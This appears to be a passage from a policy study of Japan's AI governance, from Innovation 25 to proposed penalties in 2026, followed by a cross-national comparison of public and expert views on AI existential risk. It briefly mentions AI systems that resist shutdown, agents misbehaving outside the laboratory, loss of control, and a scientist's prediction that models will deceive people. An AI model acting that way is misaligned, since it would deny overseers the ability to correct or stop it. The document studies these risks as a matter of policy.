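In 2007 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's first cabinet adopted Innovation 25, a plan for what Japan should look like in 2025. Officials illustrated it with a day in the life of a fictional family, the Inobes, whose name plays on the word "innovation". Three generations of the family live together with a household robot called Inobe-kun.

Jennifer Robertson, an American anthropologist, criticizes this scenario in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), arguing that it uses new technology to preserve an old idea of the family and the nation. The robot does the chores and caregiving, so the wife can have children and a job without her husband doing more at home, and the country can look after its old people without admitting many foreign carers. Robertson also notes that in 2010 the city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal that comforts dementia patients, its own family register,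 a document that foreign residents cannot hold however long they have lived in Japan.

In this vision, robots are the remedy for the danger of a shrinking population, which leaves little reason to write about robots that stop obeying. But the vision did not determine even labour policy, which was its subject. In 2019 Abe's later government created a new visa for foreign workers, including carers, and Japan now has more than two million foreign workers and very few household robots.

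In a chapter of *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White study roboticists who want to build "robots with heart", or *kokoro*, a Japanese word that covers heart, mind and feeling. The roboticists present these robots as a Japanese alternative to Western machines. Katsuno and White treat this national difference as something the roboticists help to make, rather than a fixed trait that explains their work.

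*Imagining Life with AI Robots* (Klærke-Olesen, Laubjerg and Larsen, 2018), a master's thesis based on fieldwork in Tokyo, found a similar vision of AI robots as partners, which developers' assumptions about Japanese consumers helped to shape. This is some evidence that people outside the ministries share the vision. However, the researchers chose to study makers of humanlike robots, who are more likely than most people to think of a machine as a companion.

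### Human-centred AI, with and without an off switch

In 2016 the cabinet adopted the idea of Society 5.0, the stage that is supposed to follow hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. In it, digital systems would merge with physical ones to solve social problems while the economy grows. In March 2019 the government issued seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which cover human-centredness; education; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness and transparency; and innovation. The Social Principles also warn against depending too much on AI or using it to control people's behaviour.

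An earlier official text dealt more directly with machines that people cannot control. In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, proposed international principles for AI research at a G7 meeting. Her ministry's experts produced a full draft in July 2017 that included a principle of controllability. It advised developers to consider testing systems in a closed environment first, and to plan for people to shut a system down or cut it off from the network. The 2019 principles no longer gave controllability its own heading. Both texts date from the years of Society 5.0, so that vision was compatible with either including or omitting advice on shutting systems down.

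Japan returned to the subject through the G7, which it led in starting the Hiroshima AI Process at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies that follow it should look for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or train other models. According to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), a wider group of supporting countries formed in May 2024, and a system for companies to report their practices was added in 2025.

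### A law to promote AI

Japan came closer to a binding AI law in 2024 than its reputation suggests. That February, lawyers and an academic advising the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) circulated a draft on legal governance for responsible AI. They asked whether frontier models needed legal regulation and noted that Europe, the United States and China were all moving toward it. In April, the party's policy paper *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) proposed soft law with a minimum of binding law.

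The government then handed the question to two expert panels, both chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tokyo. Three of the February drafters sat on them, according to the minutes of the panels' joint meeting in February 2025. The panels had concluded in December 2024 that legal regulation should cover only matters where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, Jiji Press reported. So people who had seriously considered binding rules for frontier models took part in recommending a mostly voluntary system a year later. Their vision of AI is unlikely to have changed in the meantime.

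The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law in May 2025. The Cabinet Office says on its web page that Japan needed the law because it is behind in developing and using AI and because many people are anxious about the risks. The law created a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. Article 16 lets the government study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance and advice to the companies involved. The law sets no fine for ignoring that advice, but laws on fraud, copyright and privacy still apply.

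### "The most AI-friendly country in the world"

The LDP used this phrase as the subtitle of its April 2024 policy paper, and the government has since adopted it. The cabinet's first AI Basic Plan set out the aim in December 2025, and *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) repeated it seven months later.

"AI-friendly" means that Japan should be an easy place to build, test and above all use AI. Officials ask every organization to try AI first and learn from mistakes, in the spirit of a "perpetual beta". They have started by rolling out a government AI service to 180,000 public employees. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets organizations share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, with penalties for breaking the conditions. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*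 (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and rules that might hinder the use of AI.

The case for adopting AI quickly rests on labour figures. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 show that Japan outside Tokyo has lost about a fifth of its working-age population in 30 years, or some 15 million people. The slides also include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2 percent of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. If the estimate is roughly right, officials can measure the labour lost by delaying AI adoption, but they can only guess at the harm from a future accident.

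The other worry is dependence on foreigners. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, an economy ministry presentation at a symposium on AI safety, 鶴岡 (2025) put Japan's 2024 digital trade deficit at 6.7 trillion yen and warned that AI could widen it. The government now intends to declare that Japan will be a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). This fear of dependence recalls South Korea's old vision of nuclear power.

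This vision includes safety because people who are anxious about AI do not adopt it. In the lecture *AIの現状と課題* (2025), Shoji Watanabe lists fear of malfunctions among the reasons Japanese organizations have been slow to use AI, and Japanese caution among the reasons they have been slow to develop it. The government mainly calls the remedy "trustworthy AI", a phrase European officials also used, partly for the same commercial reason.

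### The dangers in the second plan

Officials revised the first plan after only about six months, mainly because AI agents had improved so much. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that they drafted the revision with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models in mind.

The second plan's introduction begins its discussion of risk with the misuse of people's faces and voices, and with copyright. It then covers AI's effect on human relationships, excessive dependence on AI, unclear responsibility, employment, and agents that could find a weakness in a computer system and carry out an attack by themselves. The governance section groups risks as technical, social or national security. Its example of a technical risk is a large-scale failure caused by a chain of malfunctions.

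| Concern | Main measures in the second plan | Force on AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness, voice and copyright | Guidelines on voice rights, advice for victims, ways to pay creators | Older laws, guidance |
| Dependence on AI | Research on psychological effects, education | None specific to AI |
| Employment | Surveys, retraining | None specific to AI |
| Cyberattacks by agents | Tests of government systems, evaluation of frontier models | Older laws and guidance, with new duties proposed |
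| Chains of malfunctions | Technical standards that build control functions into models | Guidance, with new duties proposed |

The English translation of the plan never uses the phrase "loss of control" or mentions human extinction. The closest passages cover the control functions in the table and better ways to evaluate models, trace them and equip them with guardrails. These measures could help against an AI system that resists shutdown, but the plan does not identify such systems as a concern. Its opening pages mention "AI creating AI" as one of the technology's recent advances, while China's safety framework, two months later, treated much the same development as a danger.

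The plan covers human responsibility in more detail. Officials want people to solve problems with agents while "retaining responsibility" for decisions, and a footnote lists three arrangements under discussion. A human "in the loop" takes part in the task itself, a human "on the loop" designs and watches over the process, and a human "in the lead" keeps the initiative and uses AI as a tool. But responsibility is different from control, since a hospital manager could be fully responsible for an agent that orders medicines and still be unable to stop it.

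The plan contains a subsection on strengthening "people skills and humanness", which covers creativity, judgment and the capacity to answer for one's decisions. The vision of partnership seems to shape the list of dangers. If AI is to be a colleague, it matters a great deal whether people rely on it too much, lose their own skills or no longer know who is responsible. But the proposed remedies are mostly research, education and further discussion, so these concerns are prominent in the plan but have only weak institutional support.

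Officials are more specific about how to stop agents in the AI Guidelines for Business, a less prominent document. The two ministries in charge are preparing a new edition for March 2027 that would organize advice on limiting agents' permissions and halting them when something goes wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The new edition would bring back the 2017 advice on an off switch, still without making it a requirement.

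### An institute that writes guides

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a human-centred state in which systems are safe, fair, private, secure and transparent. The definition covers physical, psychological and economic risks to society but does not mention whether people can control a system.

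Most of the institute's output helps companies check their own products. It publishes one guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released free software for running such tests. It has also written handbooks on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. One of its working groups has more than 30 member organizations and includes teams for robotics and healthcare, two fields where Japan hopes to use AI as its population ages.

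The institute takes part in joint tests with its counterparts abroad, including one on how well evaluations work in different languages. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. But in March 2026 it still described building facilities for third-party evaluation as future work. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. When the government looks into a case under Article 16, the institute can provide technical support.

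The institute is also small. In March 2026 it had about 30 people, some of them part-time, and it estimated that the American centre had 60 and the British institute 200. The first Basic Plan called for an immediate increase to about twice the existing staff. In the second, officials promise to recruit more experts but give no number. The institute blames a shortage of specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose layers of governance make a quick response difficult. This is plausible, since 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part in it.

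Politicians want Japan's AI Safety Institute to do more. In December 2025, an LDP proposal called for developers worldwide to ask the institute to evaluate frontier models before release, with the British institute as the benchmark. The second plan assigns it the evaluation of frontier AI "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". This task is much closer to the work of American agencies than to writing handbooks.

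### Who sets the agenda

The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy, but two ministries have long shaped the details. The communications ministry handles disinformation and much of the Hiroshima Process, and the economy ministry handles robots, chips and industrial use. The institute's secretariat is part of an agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency jointly oversee. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, also holds a senior post at Sompo, an insurance group. The second plan names the ministries responsible for each measure. No measure specifically addresses loss of control, so no ministry is assigned responsibility for it.

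Industry had several seats on the two panels behind the 2025 law. Fujitsu, Sony's research company and the data centre company Sakura Internet each had someone on at least one of the two panels, and an NEC employee represented Keidanren, the main business federation. A consumer association also had a seat.

Rights holders raised their concerns mainly from outside the panels, through public comments. The government received 4,557 comments on the panels' draft report, 93 percent of them from individuals. The official summary lists organizations of newspaper publishers, record companies, music rights holders and animators among the respondents. Since 2019, Japan's copyright law has allowed developers to train AI on protected works in many cases, which gives creators a strong reason to organize. Their concerns come first in the second plan's account of risk.

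Far fewer people worry about extinction. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a computer scientist, leads the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit that hopes for AI in harmony with humanity. He is also active in the AI Alignment Network, a research association that Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, a national research institute, helped found. AI Safety Tokyo runs discussion groups, and Noeon Research, a Tokyo company, organized an international conference on technical AI safety in 2024. RIKEN is a partner of Japan's AI Safety Institute, so the community has some access. It has no visible campaign comparable to those in Washington or Brussels.

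Yamakawa's research is interesting for the theory because he starts from partnership with machines and still takes the risk of extinction seriously. He and his colleagues study "post-singularity symbiosis," or how humanity could survive and flourish alongside a superintelligence that it might not be able to control. The government has adopted the hope of living with machines but not the concern about extinction.

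This could change without much public notice. An expert group is revising the official list of AI risks for the business guidelines, but officials have withheld the briefing papers for all three of its meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

### From advice to orders

*AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a Cabinet Office working group's November 18 outline of planned changes to the 2025 law. The changes would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders, and the safety institute would get a larger role. The rules would also cover foreign services with enough users in Japan.

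The rules would cover AI that could cause serious disruption through misuse, for example in cyberattacks or terrorism with biological or nuclear weapons, or by behaving unexpectedly. "Behaving unexpectedly" is a cautious description of a risk that includes loss of control. According to the Chinese site IT之家, Kyodo News wrote more bluntly that the bill addresses the threat of AI running out of control.

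The working group calls the penalties "indirect". A company that released a model without adequate safeguards would not be punished immediately. Officials would first ask for a report or recommend a remedy, and the company would face a penalty only if it refused to cooperate. The group does not say how large the penalty would be or how capable a model must be for the rules to apply. It also insists that regulating the development and use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI need not change.

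One reason for the bill is that advice did not always work. The group wrote that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, though it did not name them. It also cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. The same month, the government unveiled a $63 million package against AI-assisted attacks, described in Ofonagoro's *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) presents cyberattacks as the bill's central concern.

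The companies wanted different things. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and that it supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a release. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, wanted any rules to apply to foreign services too, so that they would not burden only companies in Japan.

The government has been more careful abroad. At an international meeting in France in November, Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final declaration, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet.

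### Partnership, lag or habit?

The vision of partnership explains some of the subjects Japanese officials discuss, such as dependence on AI and the division of work between people and machines. It is much worse at explaining why their rules are soft, because officials and advisers with broadly the same vision recommended an off switch in 2017, considered binding law for frontier models in early 2024, chose a law without fines in 2025 and proposed penalties in 2026.

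Economic lag is a better explanation for the 2025 law, and the government openly cites it. A country that wants more AI investment has reason to avoid rules that might deter investors. But lag can also make regulation less of a burden on domestic companies, since much of it falls on foreign ones, as it does in the European Union. Lag alone does not lead to soft law, since South Korea is also ageing quickly and trying to catch up in AI, yet its AI law includes fines.

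The habits of Japanese ministries seem to best explain the form of the rules. Officials have long preferred administrative guidance, in which a ministry makes a request and the company usually agrees, partly because it will need the ministry's goodwill later. In 2021 an expert report for the economy ministry concluded that general binding rules for AI were unnecessary for the time being, and favoured guidelines that officials could revise quickly. Article 16 applies administrative guidance to AI. This probably works less well on a developer in California that has few dealings with the ministry. The proposed penalties would fix this weakness, and officials would still begin by asking.

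Ministries can write guidance about any danger, so their habit of doing so does not explain which dangers get attention. Copyright became prominent partly because creators had organizations and a grievance. Cyberattacks already had victims, and the government had a budget and agencies for dealing with them. Loss of control had only a few researchers working on it, and it entered the proposed law only after AI agents had begun to misbehave outside the laboratory. The working group has yet to decide what "unexpected behaviour" includes. If officials apply the term to a model that resists shutdown, Japan will have a legal duty concerning loss of control while still aiming to be the most AI-friendly country in the world.

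## How do publics and experts respond to existential-risk arguments?

How much the public worries about a danger doesn't determine whether governments act on it. Polls give some support to the claim, often made by journalists and campaigners, that Americans fear AI while Chinese and Japanese people welcome it. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the question asked, and one well-known comparison uses students in one country and adults of all ages in another.

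### Four questions that sound alike

It helps to separate four attitudes: general worry about AI, belief that AI could cause human extinction, the priority people give to that risk, and support for regulation. A person can feel nervous about AI without believing that it could wipe out humanity. People who do believe this may still fear nuclear war more, and fraud or lost jobs may lead people to want strict rules even if they find the idea of extinction absurd. Americans' answers from 2023 show how much these attitudes can differ.

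| What the question measures | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | I worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| Belief | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| Belief, compared with other dangers | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Priority | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
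| Regulation | A federal agency should regulate AI, much as one regulates medicines | 70% |

The priority figure comes from a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites. The other figures come from an April 2023 online poll of 2,444 adults by the research group Rethink Priorities, which adjusted the results to match the population.

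The 70 percent who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority and the 4 percent who named AI as the most likely cause of extinction were answering different questions. People can call many risks a priority, but they can name only one as the most likely cause, and 42 percent chose nuclear war. A campaigner and a sceptic could each quote an accurate figure from the same year and give opposite impressions of public concern.

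Smaller changes in wording matter too. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within ten years, 9 percent said it was at least moderately likely. When YouGov set no time limit, 44 percent called it at least somewhat likely. Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and with more answer options, and 48 percent expected more good than harm.

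### What international surveys find

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published in May 2026, is one of the few comparisons that cover all four publics. The company surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025, and reported the answers of Gen Z, born from about 1997. Asked how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were, 40 percent of Gen Z respondents in the United States said "very serious", compared with 24 percent in Germany, 13 percent in China and 12 percent in Japan.

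Answers also varied considerably within Europe. The figure was 31 percent in Poland, 20 percent in Spain, 18 percent in France, 16 percent in the Netherlands and 13 percent in Italy. The same AI Act and official vision of trustworthy AI apply in all five countries, yet young Poles answered more like Americans and young Italians more like Chinese respondents. India, whose government also hopes AI will speed up development, matched the United States at 40 percent.

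GlobeScan's samples average fewer than 1,000 people per country, and Gen Z is only part of each, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. The gap between the United States and China is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The survey question also doesn't mention extinction. A student who expects AI to take the job she is training for could reasonably call AI's dangers very serious, and GlobeScan links the results to worries about work.

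Italy's results show how much survey findings depend on who answers and what the pollster asks. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers adults of all ages in 25 countries, including Japan and several EU members but not China. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI's growing presence in daily life. Futurism reported that Italians were among the most concerned, along with Americans, Australians and Brazilians. Italy ranks near the bottom of the other list.

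Japan's low figure does not mean that Japanese people are enthusiastic about AI, since someone can expect little good from it without seeing it as a grave danger to the world. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* connects scepticism about AI there with economic insecurity, and notes research in which people on non-standard contracts feared losing their jobs to AI more than others did. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, based on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to damage their economy, but Canadians, Australians and Britons were also unusually nervous. These countries have different AI policies but share a language, and therefore a good deal of news and entertainment.

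*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the closest thing to an international measure of belief in existential risk, though its survey omits Japan. The survey used online panels of 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average rating for two of them.

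| Country | Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 |

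Every country's average is above the midpoint of 4, including China's. On the first statement, the gap between France and Italy (0.80) is larger than the gap between the United States and China (0.70). Answers also vary within each country, typically falling about 1.5 points from the national average, roughly twice either gap. China stands out more on losing control, where its average is about a point below that of the United States.

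Some of the differences may come from translation. In the German questionnaire, unchecked AI "will" be an existential threat, while most other versions, including the English and Chinese ones, use "could". Agreeing with "will" takes more conviction, so Germans are probably more worried than their score suggests. The word "unchecked" inflates the scores in every version, because respondents have to imagine that nobody is doing anything about the danger.

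Taiwan's result counts against the idea that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions keep people calm about powerful machines. Taiwan shares those traditions with mainland China, but its average is closer to Spain's. Taiwan has a different political system, freer media and a different place in the chip industry, any of which could matter more than the shared traditions. Mainland respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

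In the paper, which is mainly about military AI, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use once other attitudes were taken into account. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people think their own army should have a technology if it is dangerous, or that people who rate the risks highly simply think AI is important. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the first is the logic of an arms race. If it is right, a frightened public might support a faster programme as readily as a pause.

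Support fell in all nine countries when a system could kill without a human decision. Average support for such a system fell below the midpoint only in Britain, though respondents everywhere agreed that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. The question described the weapon as a defence system that destroys enemy units, which probably made it easier to accept.

AI regulation is popular nearly everywhere. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in seven countries, including China, Germany and the United States but not Japan. Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The researchers then showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals that put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally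 or internationally. They varied these features at random so they could estimate how much each one raised support for a proposal.

Overall, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it put safety first. The preference was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but their preference was weak enough that it could be due to chance. They want regulation about as much as Americans do, but it is less clear that they want it to put safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Germans preferred international rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

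### Chinese students and American adults

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, about the most likely causes of human extinction. AI ranked last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This result seems consistent with Chinese leaders' description of AI as an engine of development.

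However, Rethink Priorities had asked Americans nearly the same question a year earlier, and AI came last there too. Only 4 percent chose it, half as many as chose a pandemic. Since the result is similar in both countries, it cannot explain how they differ. AI may have ranked last because the alternatives are more familiar, since people have seen photographs of Hiroshima and lived through COVID-19, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale.

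The two groups diverged on other questions. The students opposed a six-month pause in developing large AI systems by 43 to 35 percent, while Americans supported one by 51 to 25 percent. Eighty percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48 percent of Americans. Seventeen percent of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 44 percent of Americans told YouGov that extinction was at least somewhat likely.

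The Chinese respondents were young, highly educated students and the Americans were adults of every kind, so these surveys still don't compare China with the United States. Harvard undergraduates are a closer match for the Chinese students. In a 2024 survey of 273 of them, about 40 percent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, against 70 percent of American voters who were given the identically worded statement the year before. This gap of about 30 points within one country could reflect the difference between elite students and the wider public, or the difference in year. It is about as large as the gap between the Chinese students and the Americans in the YouGov poll. Giving the same statement to students at Tsinghua and Harvard in the same month would be a much better test.

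The Chinese students' answers also depended on the question. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, so the students were evidently not just repeating official views. But they gave their WeChat accounts to receive payment, which might have made them cautious on more political questions, such as whether the Chinese government should regulate AI (85 percent said it should).

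A smaller study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared a convenience sample of 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future, so on average only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese participants rated each scenario. The Germans were generally more cautious. But the researchers calculated that perceived risk counted for less in the Germans' overall judgement of a scenario than in the Chinese participants', and perceived benefit for more, which doesn't fit the stereotype of the risk-averse German. With so few people, both findings are weak evidence about either country.

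### Do warnings of extinction distract or persuade?

Critics of existential-risk campaigns often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a version of this argument when they say that stories about risk crowd out alternatives. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits.

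The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or lost jobs, and present harms remained the greater worry throughout. This is good evidence against the simple version of the criticism, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, at least for a few headlines read in one sitting. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a citizen can add a worry without dropping another, whereas a ministry with ten specialists must decide what they work on. The experiments also don't show how Chinese, Japanese or continental European readers would react.

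Even if extinction warnings do not distract people, they do not seem to mobilize many. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw every message about three times, which produces a finer ranking than asking people to score messages one by one.

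In an experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, arguments about jobs did best, followed by arguments about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things unlike anything in their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. Nuclear weapons, which also threaten mass death, produced a large protest movement, and they attribute this to people's memories of bombed cities.

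The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI's risks, including the most extreme ones. The result is more credible in one way because the researchers were not trying to discredit the extinction argument. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. What people find compelling in a survey is also a poor guide to whether they would write to a legislator. Three sentences about extinction are a small sample of the ways to make the case.

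Attention to AI may be growing. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, discussed by Trippenbach and colleagues, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A year later, the firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and France. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The surveys covered different countries and used different lists of concerns, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a change.

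### Which experts signed

Expert statements are a different kind of evidence, because the signatories choose to speak and their names are public. The 2023 extinction statement, published with its signatories on the Center for AI Safety's website, is a single sentence and proposes no policy, which probably helped it attract people who disagree about much else. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. Signatories from China included Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now leads an institute at Tsinghua University. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian member of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, also signed.

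The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and the public approves, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed. They did so during an intense technological contest between China and the United States, when a call to stop could have looked like a concession.

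Yao and Zhang had already joined Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in helping to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants warned that uncontrolled frontier AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

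The London declaration of 2026 is mostly about nearer-term dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Loss of control appears among the broader challenges ahead. The scientists still raise it, but they now approach governments through dangers that officials already recognize.

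The Chinese signatories give much the same reasons as Western alignment researchers. MIRI quotes Yao's prediction that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng's complaint that humanity has not given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect humans. China's development vision has not stopped these scientists, some of whom advise the government, from making the argument.

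None of the best-known signatories of statements on existential risk from AI works in Japan. Signatures show that a view has respected supporters in a country, but they are a poor measure of how common the view is, because nobody counts the researchers who read a statement and declined to sign it.

### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys can reach researchers who do not sign statements, but their wording can also be a problem. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked about 20,000 AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of those who answered put it at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought assumed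 an existential-risk perspective.

About 2,800 researchers responded, or 14 percent of those contacted. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the result is too high, though researchers who dismiss the subject may also have been eager to respond. A researcher who has never thought about the question may write 5 percent because it seems like a small number.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which nearly 4,000 researchers could name their concerns in their own words. Existential risk was not among the ten most common. Most wrote about how people use AI, including misuse. The two surveys can be consistent, because a researcher could put a 5 percent chance on catastrophe and still think first of disinformation when asked what worries her. But a 5 percent chance of extinction would be extraordinarily high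 for any other technology, so the absence of existential risk from the top ten suggests that many respondents either do not take their own estimates seriously or see no way to act on them.

Good regional comparisons are scarce. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74 years. That does not fit the idea that Asian experts are calm because they doubt such machines are possible. But Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields gave more cautious forecasts in a 2023 survey that Corvino and Li cite. About three quarters thought that AI at or above the human level was achievable, and most of them did not expect it before 2050. Neither result shows whether Chinese researchers think such a system would be dangerous.

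### Do officials follow experts or the public?

The United States would have some of the strictest AI rules if public opinion drove policy, but the federal government has ruled out compulsory licences. Americans are among the most worried people in most of these surveys and prefer safety to innovation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 41 percent feared too little federal regulation of AI and 27 percent too much. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the US approach the least consistent with what citizens in their survey want and the European Union's the closest.

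Even in Europe, the match between public opinion and policy may be partly coincidence. In the 2026 survey, the French agreed most strongly that AI could pose an existential threat and Italians agreed least, but in late 2023 both countries' governments resisted binding duties on foundation models. Opinion may have changed in between, but it seems unlikely to explain their resistance. Opinion and policy also seem to diverge in Japan, where young people were the least alarmed in GlobeScan's survey but the government is now preparing penalties.

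Official texts match expert opinion better than public opinion, especially in China. The public there is less worried than most, but official frameworks now describe deception and loss of control in terms that Yao and Bengio would both recognize. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectual leaders help inspire and frame Chinese policy, which does not all come from the top. In Brussels, experts wrote the code that names loss of control. The link between expert opinion and policy is weaker in Washington. The June 2026 order and the London declaration both focus on cyberattacks, but officials and scientists were reacting to the same new models and may have reached that focus independently.

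Officials also choose which experts to invite, so a match between official texts and expert advice doesn't necessarily mean that officials follow "the experts". In Brussels, the two matched in both 2019 and 2025, although the 2025 experts took uncontrollable AI far more seriously than the 2019 experts did.

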